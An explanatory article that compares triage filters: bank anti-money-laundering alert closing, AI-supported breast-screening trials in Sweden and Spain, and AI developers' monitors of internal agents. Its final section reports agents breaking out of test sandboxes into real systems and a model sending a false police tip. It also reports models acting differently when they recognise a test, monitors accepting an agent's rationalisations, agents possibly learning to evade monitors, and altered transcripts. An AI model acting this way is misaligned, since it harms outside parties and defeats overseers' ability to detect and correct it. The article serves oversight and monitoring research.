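The order gave the bank 15 days to appoint a compliance committee, made up mostly of directors who are not bank employees, and 90 days to submit a plan. Outside consultants must assess the whole anti-money-laundering program and give the OCC a copy of their report. The bank must also set thresholds that suit its risks, consider what it knows about customers when it reviews alerts, clear any backlog promptly and employ enough trained staff. It needs controls to make sure its monitoring still works when it adds a product or line of business.

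Under the order, a second review will look for "any previously unreported suspicious activity." The bank must propose the review's scope, and the OCC must accept it. American Banker connects this look-back with the automatically closed alerts, which are an obvious place to start, but the order's wording is broader. If the consultant reviewed only those alerts, it would miss transactions that the badly adjusted first filter never flagged. The consultant must list any recommended reports that the bank decides not to file, with the bank's reasons, and the OCC can extend the review.

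The order contains little about the triage system itself. It does not ban automatic closing, set a maximum closure rate or specifically require the bank to sample closed alerts. The OCC's 2024 order against Bank of America was stricter on this point, requiring independent validation of thresholds, data and models. Community Federal's more general duties could lead to the same tests, but only if the consultants and examiners insist on them. American Banker notes that this is the OCC's second action against Community Federal since 2020, and that the first required a strategic plan to control money-laundering risk.

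### When a language model closes the alert

A conventional triage model produces a score. An agent built on a language model can open the customer's file, search for news reports, compare the payments with the customer's stated business and write an explanation for closing the alert. Staff can give it instructions in ordinary language, so it doesn't need thousands of past decisions to start. It may also detect details in an invoice or email that a table of numbers leaves out.

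Tests such as *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, described earlier, measure whether a model makes the right decision, but they can't show how a bank supervisor responds to a persuasive explanation for a wrong one. DNB could spot some of bunq's bad closures because the reasons were obviously wrong, such as describing an incoming payment as an expense. For the restaurant owner's deposits, a language model might write that the amounts are consistent with weekend trade at a restaurant of this size and that the owner has been a customer of the bank for six years. This sounds like the result of an investigation, even if the model had no sales figures. A checker who reads the explanation first may look only for facts that support it.

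The checker should therefore decide what to do with the alert before reading the model's explanation. Staff can also change an important fact in a test file and see whether the decision changes. If the agent closes the alert "because the deposits match the restaurant's sales," it should not close it for the same reason after staff halve the sales figure in the file.

A conventional threshold is a number that someone can look up. When a language model writes "close" or "escalate," the threshold depends on the instructions, the information in the file and the model itself. It can shift when a vendor replaces the model, even if nobody at the bank has changed a setting. If an update raises the closure rate for 10,000 alerts from 90% to 93%, the number reaching investigators falls from 1,000 to 700, a 30% drop that staff may welcome.

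A new version may close different alerts even if the closure rate stays the same. Before each update, the bank should run the current and new versions on a fixed set of old alerts that people have reviewed carefully, then examine every decision that changed. The test also needs recent alerts, since criminals' methods change. SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative AI, so a bank can't rely on that guidance to decide when an update needs validation.

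bunq's records suggest what else the bank should keep. For every automatic closure, someone should be able to find the original alert, the version of the software, the information it used and the decision it made. Without a consistent alert number, even an honest explanation is hard to check. With these records, a bank that finds a fault can list every alert the faulty version closed.

Software repeats an error wherever the same conditions occur, so one bad assumption about restaurants could close thousands of alerts before anyone notices. But the repetition also makes the error easier to trace than the mistakes of 30 tired investigators, which differ from day to day and have no single fault behind them. Once staff understand the software's error, they can reopen the affected alerts and run them through a corrected system.

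### Tired reviewers miss cases too

Careful human review of every alert may be too high a standard for judging automatic closing, because many banks can't provide it. U.S. Bank's staff never looked at most of the customers that the bank's wire queries flagged. At bunq, people were responsible for the closures that DNB criticized.

Suppose ten investigators have a combined 1,500 hours a month to review the 10,000 alerts in the earlier example, or nine minutes per alert. If software closes 9,000, they can spend 90 minutes on each of the rest. For the table, suppose also that investigators recognize 60% of real cases when they have nine minutes per alert and 90% when they have 90 minutes.

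| | People review everything | Software closes 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that people review | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Real cases lost to the software | 0 | 90 |
| Real cases lost to the reviewers | 160 | 31 |
| Real cases reported | 240 | 279 |

The bank reports 39 more cases with the software, even though the software wrongly closes 90. The result depends on how much the extra time helps investigators. If they already recognized more than about 70% of cases in nine minutes, the bank would do better without automatic closing. The bank can measure that percentage by planting known cases in the queue, and it should do so before it buys the software.

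The benefit also disappears if the bank responds to the saved time by cutting investigators. With one investigator instead of ten, the remaining 1,000 alerts would again get nine minutes each. If that investigator still recognized 60% of real cases, the bank would report 186, fewer than before automation. According to the OCC, Community Federal had weak staffing as well as faulty triage, so its software was not giving a well-staffed team more time for difficult cases.

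Ranking alerts would be a safer first step than closing them. A bank could let the model order the alerts for several months while people still reviewed all of them, and count the real cases near the bottom of the list. This would cost more at first, but the bank would learn which real cases automatic closing would have missed while it could still report them. If it then let the software close some alerts, it could start with the types that had produced no real cases in a large enough sample, and keep sending a random share of those alerts to investigators.

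## Breast screening in Sweden: AI triage tested in a randomised trial

The comparison between reviewing every alert and letting software close most of them used invented numbers, but researchers in Sweden have real ones for breast screening. They randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read it. The researchers then waited two years to see which cancers each method had missed.

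Having two readers for each mammogram is standard in European screening because the second finds some cancers the first misses, about 0.44 per 1,000 women according to one meta-analysis. But the second reading doubles the work, nearly all of it on healthy women, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### How the trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022, as part of the national screening program. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that any woman eligible for screening could take part and that only 172 of 106,106 opted out. The participants were therefore almost exactly the women the program normally screens.

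*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which a computer assigned each woman to a group after a radiographer had taken her images. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group it was. The radiologists did know, so they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The readers could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers were supposed to look at the images without the marks before turning them on.

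In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI, and the second could see what the first had concluded. Readers in both groups could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

The software failed to score 342 examinations, and these went to two radiologists for full human review. At TD Bank and UBS, by contrast, nobody reviewed the transactions that never reached the software.

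The researchers also decided in advance how bad a result they would tolerate. They could have stopped the trial after 80,000 women if the AI group's detection rate had been as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 (it was 6.1). They would accept at most 20% more interval cancers (cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening) in return for having fewer mammogram readings to do. U.S. Bank's committee never set a comparable limit on how much suspicious activity the bank could miss because of its alert caps.

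### What the trial found

Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals. In the table, "recall" means the share of cancers caught, as it did earlier. Doctors call that share "sensitivity" and use "recall" for calling a woman back for more tests.

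| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| The same, per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Recall | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |

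With 44% fewer readings, the AI group's radiologists found 29% more cancers (9% to 51%) and raised almost the same number of false alarms.

The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial passed its main test. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases." The AI group did have fewer, but the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are also compatible with AI-supported screening causing up to 17 more interval cancers than double reading in a group of this size.

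The gain varied by type of cancer. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, compared with 40 in the control group. These tumors can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely than most to turn up between screenings. The numbers are small, so the difference may be due to chance. But a filter can improve detection overall while worsening it for one type of case, so a bank comparing two filters should also compare them by type of crime.

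### Cancers that surface by themselves

A missed breast cancer often grows until the woman finds a lump or has other symptoms. Once a doctor diagnoses it, the cancer registry records it, whatever score the software gave her. Researchers can therefore count missed cancers among women with low scores by linking the registry to the screening records, without having anyone review a sample of their images. They need the scores to do this, because a total for the whole group doesn't show whether one radiologist or two read the images of the women with missed cancers.

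The number of interval cancers also matters for patients' health, because these cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *A second set of eyes* that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer.

A missed tumor causes symptoms, such as a lump, whether or not anyone is looking for it. Missed money laundering produces no such sign, and although police inquiries uncover some cases, they are only the ones someone chose to pursue. A bank therefore has to sample the cases its filter left out.

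Interval cancers are still an imperfect count of the filter's mistakes, because some were not visible at screening or had not yet developed. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They found nothing abnormal in 82 (69%) and classified the other 37 as potentially missed. No filter or reader could have been expected to catch most of the 82. Random assignment deals with much of this problem, since both groups should have had about the same number of undetectable cancers.

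Other missed cancers grow too slowly to appear in the count. Adding the interval cancers to those found at screening gives about 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have nearly the same number of cancers. Part of the gap of 65 may be chance, but the rest probably consists of cancers that two radiologists missed and that had caused no symptoms by the next screening. If the control group also had 420 cancers, its recall was about 62%, not 74%.

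Some of those slow cancers might never have harmed anyone. Finding them would raise the AI group's recall without helping the patients, who might be treated unnecessarily. It is somewhat reassuring that 53 of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were invasive, and that each group had three of the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. Longer follow-up would show how many of the extra cancers mattered.

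### What a bank could copy

A bank could randomly assign its alerts in the same way, sending half straight to investigators and half through the triage layer. In the earlier example with 10,000 alerts a month, full review led to 240 reports and triage to 279. Splitting the alerts equally would produce about 120 reports a month from full review and 140 from triage. Chance could explain that difference, but if the pattern held for six months, the totals would be about 720 and 840, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

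This would show which arrangement leads to more reports, including the benefit of giving investigators more time per alert. It would not show the cases missed in both halves, because the bank has no equivalent of the cancer registry to identify them later.

MASAI's measure of missed cases takes a long time to produce. The last woman joined in December 2022, and the final results came out in January 2026. By then the software had a newer version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the trial's version, 1.7, with version 2.1 on past Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new one.

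The update performed clearly better on cancers that radiologists had already found but no better on those they had missed, so a clinic that tested it only on the first group would have seen only the improvement. Model A in the first section had the same weakness, though part of the explanation here may be that many interval cancers show no sign on the image that any software could detect.

### What the trial did not test

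In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each image. A low score reduced the human attention an image received, but the radiologist could still call the woman back. Radiologists also overruled high scores. In the first 80,000 women, the software flagged 490 examinations as extremely high risk, and radiologists called back only 189 of those women, 136 of whom had cancer. The results therefore can't be used to defend a system like Community Federal's, which closed alerts on its own.

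The trial also tested two uses of AI together. The software decided how many people would read each image, and its marks helped them read the riskier ones. The marks may have helped readers find more extra cancers than were missed because some images had no second reader, so a hospital that adopted only the triage could get a worse result.

Lång and colleagues show where the cancers were among the women in the AI group at the 80,000 mark:

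| AI score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The six cancers in the first row are only those that a single radiologist found, without any marks, while knowing that the software considered the woman low risk. Others may have been missed, so the row is not enough reason to stop reading low-scoring images. The researchers wanted the low-risk rating to influence radiologists because it could reduce false alarms. But it could also make them quicker to dismiss a real cancer, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the software over time.

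The result is also specific to the trial's setting. The trial used one version of one AI system, images from one manufacturer's machines, and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one center, where readers call back few women by international standards. A different cutoff for sending scans to a second reader would need its own test. England began a larger study in November 2026, due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

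### Images that no radiologist reads

A Spanish trial went further and let AI clear low-risk images without a radiologist. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarizes it. The trial used the same version of Transpara as MASAI on 31,301 women in Córdoba. The software classified images scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

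As a safeguard, two radiologists also read every woman's mammograms in the standard way, without AI. The women therefore still got the usual care, and the researchers could see what the software would have missed. Few banks could afford to review every case below the threshold in this way.

The software cleared 19,917 examinations, reducing the reading by 63.6%. The AI method found 228 cancers and the standard method found 198. The AI method also called back 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, or about 220 more women for 30 more cancers. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this increase was within the trial's limit, but the rate rose by 14.8% in relative terms and the limit was 5%.

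The standard method found 24 cancers that the AI method missed. Radiologists using AI had reviewed 13 of these and dismissed them. The software had cleared the other 11, about one in every 1,800 examinations it cleared. Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, a newer three-dimensional imaging technique. Based on the reported workloads, the software missed about one cancer per 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations it cleared, compared with one per 5,400 mammograms. Either the software is weaker on three-dimensional images or radiologists can see more in them. Eleven cases are too few to settle this, but a program that uses both techniques should check the threshold separately for each.

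These figures exclude cancers that both methods missed, and OncoDaily notes that the design did not allow the researchers to assess interval cancers. Both methods found 174 of the same cancers, so the capture-recapture formula would give an estimate of about seven missed by both, which is almost certainly too low. At the rates in the Swedish trial, around 50 of these women would have an interval cancer. If a third of those cancers were visible at screening, as in the Swiss review, both methods missed more than 15.

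*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. This study has a similar gap, because the 2.7% is a share of the cancers radiologists caught and leaves out those they missed.

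If a screening program stopped reading low-risk images, it would lose the second check that protected the women in Córdoba. It could still use the cancer registry to find interval cancers, look up each woman's earlier score, and have a radiologist re-examine her image, mixed in with images of healthy women so that the radiologist doesn't know which is which. This would take far fewer readings than checking a random sample, in which thousands of images might contain one or two cancers. But a fault in a software update could go unnoticed for a year or more until those cancers were diagnosed, and the software would have cleared many other women in the meantime.

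## AI developers: automated monitors that choose what staff review

An AI developer that monitors its own systems has no equivalent of the cancer registry to show what it missed. Its staff use AI agents that write code, run commands and browse the web, and each agent leaves a transcript of what it wrote and did. Nobody could read every transcript, so a monitor, usually another AI model, screens them and picks the few that people will see.

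These monitors are now the main way AI companies oversee agents used internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a post about the work of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response. (Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions.) The first layer is activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model while it works. The next three are a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. As at a bank, the check that uses the fewest resources comes first, and presumably fewer cases reach each later stage.

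The probes sample every token (a word or part of one) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says they use about 20% extra computing.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers a model's path from research through internal use to public release. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI monitors all internal work in which a model uses tools. Before a public release, staff also review the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behavior has changed.

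In one case from the summary, on September 20, 2026, an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop the job, but it doesn't shorten the time people spend deciding.

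OpenAI has published some figures on how many cases reach people, but they describe an earlier system that used its GPT-5.4 model to monitor coding agents. In March, Ellis (2026) reported in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that the system had screened tens of millions of transcripts over five months and sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is roughly seven alerts a day or, if the total was 30 million transcripts, about one alert per 30,000.

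A thousand alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of what it should have caught. OpenAI had one outside comparison, the cases that employees reported on their own, and the monitor had flagged all of them. But employees tend to notice the more obvious cases, so this is a fairly easy test.

The worst known monitoring failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitor was not running on the model responsible, because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later estimate that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, made with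 hindsight, but it suggests that running the monitor on more models would have helped more than a better threshold.

### Anthropic's look-back

Anthropic also had a coverage gap. It monitored its internal coding agents after the fact, but it reviewed only a sample of transcripts from most of its evaluations, the tests it runs on models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work had missed evaluations.

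OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Like Bank of America, which relied on warnings from other institutions, Anthropic acted after someone else's discovery.

Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, staff were collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when they found that the search had left out a group of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. That group contained a fourth incident, from January.

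Anthropic then extended the look-back to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The extended look-back found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

| | OpenAI's routine monitoring, five months to March 2026 | Anthropic's wider look-back, August to September 2026 |
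|---|---|---|
| Transcripts screened | Tens of millions | About 481 million |
| What did the scoring | GPT-5.4 | A scan for signs of internet access, then Claude |
| Passed on | About 1,000 moderate alerts, to people | 9.2 million transcripts, to Claude |
| Most serious findings | None at the highest level | Four incidents, all known already |

The first scan excluded about 472 million transcripts. That makes sense when searching for break-ins over the internet, but the scan would miss an agent that damaged Anthropic's own code without going online.

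Neither column contains an error rate. The closest thing is Anthropic's test of its monitors on incidents it already knew about. Anthropic wrote in its summary that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, catch such behavior "reliably," but it gave no percentage. The classifiers in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Even if those three were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a recall anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, though they caught the others.

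Anthropic found that human reviewers had also made mistakes, wrongly dismissing flags on some training environments (the tasks used to train its models) as false alarms. As a result, flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags but gave no figure for how often reviewers wrongly dismissed them.

The evidence for Google DeepMind comes from an outside study rather than from alert counts. *Landmark new METR report*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, discusses METR's research with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on whether agents could start operating inside AI companies without permission. Because the research asked what agents could do without being stopped, its findings can't be used to calculate the recall of DeepMind's monitors, meaning the share of problem cases they flag.

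### A false tip, found two months later

Some minor incidents took a long time to come to light. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types of incident, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic didn't name the organizations involved. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a Claude model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site in July. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm, but about two months passed before Anthropic had found and reported it, a delay the police called "unacceptable."

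The two months include both the time to find the tip and the time to report it. A developer can find such tips sooner by monitoring more transcripts or monitoring them faster. When a developer reviews only a random tenth of its transcripts, a single false tip has a 90% chance of escaping review and may never be found. If the tip came from an evaluation, Anthropic's practice of sampling evaluations may explain part of the delay. To report tips sooner, a developer needs a rule about whom to tell and by when, like the filing deadline for suspicious activity reports.

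### What the bank practices would cost

Suppose a developer's agents produce 6 million transcripts a month, and 200 alerts reach its staff. These numbers are close to OpenAI's earlier figures if it screened 30 million transcripts in five months. Suppose also that reviewing an alert takes a person 30 minutes, and reading a transcript that the monitor did not flag takes 15.

| Practice | Work in an average month | Reviewer hours |
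|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the present alerts | 200 alerts | 100 |
| Activity inventory | One person checks the counts for a week | 40 |
| Independent validation | Two outside testers for three weeks, twice a year | 40 |
| Second monitor of different origin | 100 alerts that only the second monitor raised | 50 |
| Sampling unflagged work | 600 transcripts | 150 |
| Lower threshold, based on risk | 200 more alerts | 100 |
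| Total | | 480 |

The whole program would need three full-time people, while the current alerts need less than one. That's a small expense for a company that can afford to spend a fifth more on computing for a monitor. The estimate leaves out engineers' time and computing costs, and 15 minutes is optimistic for a long transcript. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

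### Knowing where the agents are

A developer's inventory would list every place where a model runs, including training, evaluations, staff coding tools and tests run by outside partners. It would show which monitor covers each one and who is responsible for it.

The developer also has a good independent count, because its servers record how much text the models produce. Staff can compare this total with the amount the monitor received. A large gap would mean that agents were working somewhere the monitor didn't cover.

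OpenAI reports doing something close to this for research. Its *Control Room* describes a system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, including training and evaluation. The same system can stop a job within 35 seconds, and output also stops if the system itself fails. When the feed at UBS failed, wire transfers kept going through and nobody saw them. A developer can tolerate interruptions to research, but a bank could hardly block every payment whenever its monitoring broke down.

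Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. One outside partner built the tests behind all four of Anthropic's incidents, so an inventory also has to include partners. Anthropic now asks organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check before every evaluation that the environment is properly isolated and to monitor the model throughout.

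### Letting outsiders test the monitor

Independent validation of a monitor means that people who did not build it look for work it doesn't cover and behavior it fails to flag. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) tested OpenAI's system for three weeks and found gaps in its coverage, and OpenAI has since expanded that coverage. In a similar three-week test that Anthropic allowed, METR (2026) found some new weaknesses but none that severely undermined Anthropic's main claims about its safeguards.

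Both exercises led to changes, which the 2011 bank guidance treated as evidence of effective challenge. Both also had competent testers with deep access to the companies' systems. The testers' independence is harder to judge, because outside testers can get access only if the developer allows it. For example, METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents rests on an eight-week agreement that can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

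A one-off search for weaknesses doesn't produce an estimate of recall, and its findings soon go out of date. monika_j and Hobbhahn's proposal is closer to what banks are supposed to do. Independent evaluators would work inside the developer and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating without permission, and can themselves be trusted. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

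### A second monitor from elsewhere

OpenAI has several layers of monitoring, but most of the monitors in these accounts were made by the same company as the models they check. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to check its coding agents, and Anthropic used Claude to review Claude's transcripts.

A developer has good reasons not to send its internal transcripts, which contain source code and research plans, to a competitor. It could instead run another company's open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers. The extra computing would probably cost more than the 50 reviewer hours in the estimate. The developer could save money by using the second monitor only for agents with access to the internet or to important systems.

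The benefit might be modest, as it was when Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families. A simple rule that works in a completely different way might add more than another language model. Anthropic's first scan is an example because it looks for web addresses, which are in the transcript whatever the agent or monitor concludes about them.

### Reading unflagged work

Reviewers who read 600 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts a month would read 3,000 in five months. If they found nothing wrong, then by the rule of three, there could still be up to about 30,000 bad transcripts among the 30 million. To show that there were fewer than 100, they would have to read 900,000. That would take 225,000 hours, or about 280 people working for the full five months.

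The developer can learn more from 3,000 readings if it samples transcripts from the agents that could do the most damage. Suppose 60,000 of the transcripts come from agents that could change the company's security settings or send data outside. If all 3,000 readings came from this group and none was bad, the limit for the group would be about 60 bad transcripts. The developer would need a separate, smaller sample of everything else.

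OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates its monitors, alongside tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. If the audits include random transcripts that no layer flagged, they are equivalent to a bank's below-threshold tests. In its look-back, Anthropic re-screened far more material than any sample would include, but it searched for only one type of incident.

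### Thresholds and the size of the staff

A developer with 200 alerts a month could easily set its threshold to match what its reviewers can handle, as U.S. Bank did with its alert caps. A threshold based on risk would depend on what the agent could do. A score of 30 might be enough to trigger human review for an agent with access to the internet and the company's code, while an agent that can only edit a test file might need a score of 80. If these thresholds produced 400 alerts instead of 200, the company would need another 100 hours of review a month.

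OpenAI has at least one rule that doesn't depend on a review queue. If its monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet, the system alerts the security team and stops the job automatically.

Anthropic's experience in spring 2026 shows another way to handle a review backlog. It was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and problems arose faster than it could fix them. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments and returned them to use only after someone had fixed them. A bank can't ask its customers to stop making payments for a month while its investigators catch up, but a developer can slow its own work, though it loses research time while competitors carry on.

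### Rare cases and short-lived models

Serious incidents are far rarer than the cases a bank looks for. Anthropic's look-back found four in 481 million transcripts. Even if it missed another 12, a random sample of 3,000 transcripts would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of them. Random sampling can't measure a monitor's recall for events this rare.

A developer can still measure milder forms of the same behavior. Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. Anthropic had seen less serious examples of both in earlier models. If a monitor regularly misses an agent that ignores a small restriction, its developer has reason to worry that it may also miss one that ignores a larger restriction.

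Planted cases can cover some of the serious cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both build transcripts in which an agent does something harmful and check whether the monitor flags them. These tests cover only the scenarios that staff think of. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that was impossible to solve within the rules and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, and its models attacked real systems under those conditions.

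A developer may replace both the agent and the monitor within months, whereas a bank might use the same filter for years. An annual validation would therefore often cover a combination of models the company no longer used. Newer models can also behave differently from the ones they replace. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

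An AI developer decides when a new model goes into service, whereas a bank can't control when money launderers change their methods. Before then, the developer can run each new monitor on a fixed set of old transcripts and each new agent under the existing monitor. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

### A monitor that makes the agent's mistakes

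If the monitor and the agent share much of their training, the monitor may accept the same bad reasons as the agent. In the incident that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors would have missed, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. The monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. A bank investigator can also believe a customer's story, but the two did not learn to reason from the same material.

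Activation probes may help because they don't rely on the agent's written explanation, but they have limits too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted in Henry). The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

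A second opinion from a person differs most from the monitor's, which is another reason to have people read some unflagged work. They should look at what the agent did before they read the agent's explanation, as bank staff should when they check cases a language model has closed.

### An agent that may know it is being watched

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In the simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic was cautious about what this implied for real work.

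This difference from banking is smaller than it appears. People who structure their deposits are responding to a rule they know about, which is why banks keep their monitoring thresholds confidential. A developer can also rely less on artificial tests. It can sample transcripts from ordinary work, and OpenAI replays records of staff coding sessions to see how a new model would behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers this deployment simulation and models' awareness of being evaluated.

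A more serious difference is that the developer trains the agent. If it penalized the agent for everything the monitor flagged, the agent might learn to hide the behavior instead of giving it up. Launderers may also learn something when a bank closes their accounts, but the bank doesn't train them. Both companies try to avoid this problem. Anthropic modified its monitor for training runs so that models would have no incentive to evade it. It also tries not to train on the reasoning that models write down before they act, but it found in the spring that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs.

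### Look-backs without a supervisor

The OCC ordered the look-backs at U.S. Bank and Bank of America, whereas Anthropic chose to do its own look-back and to make its agreement with METR. No supervisor with the OCC's powers would force an AI developer to find out what it had missed.

AI developers now have some legal duties. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework that matches its practices to California's law on frontier AI and a European code of practice. The framework's summary lists subjects including risk assessment, reporting on models and incident response, but it does not list look-backs.

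Companies have also voluntarily committed to disclosing what they find. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. Any employee can propose a case for publication, and if staff disagree, the company's own safety advisory group decides. Banks also make their own filing decisions, but the law sets the standard, and an examiner can later ask to see the file.

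Developers have one large advantage over banks in a look-back, because they can keep a complete record. A bank knows that $9,400 arrived in a restaurant owner's account, but not why she deposited it. A transcript includes the agent's commands and usually its written reasoning, though that reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. When a better monitor becomes available, the developer can run it over everything the old one cleared.

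An AI developer can also rerun part of an incident with different facts, which no bank can do with a customer's decision. Anthropic restarted its models from points in the middle of the incidents, changed the evidence they saw and watched what they did next. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous. The results helped change Anthropic's account of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude believed that its targets were part of a simulation, but by September it had concluded that misalignment was also a cause.

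A developer has to preserve both the records and the model for this to work. METR's investigators could not question the main model in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the model was no longer available, even to its own researchers. Henry notes that METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so the developer also needs to store its logs where agents can't change them.

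Re-screening can also be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis for an investigation that covered about 1,300 transcripts, plus fragments of a message board the agents had used. That is about $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged would cost around $2.8 billion. Most of them would need far less attention than the record of a break-in, but a developer still has to choose which ones to examine closely. METR also doubted whether it could trust its AI tools' findings about the agents, so people would have to check some of the transcripts that re-screening cleared.
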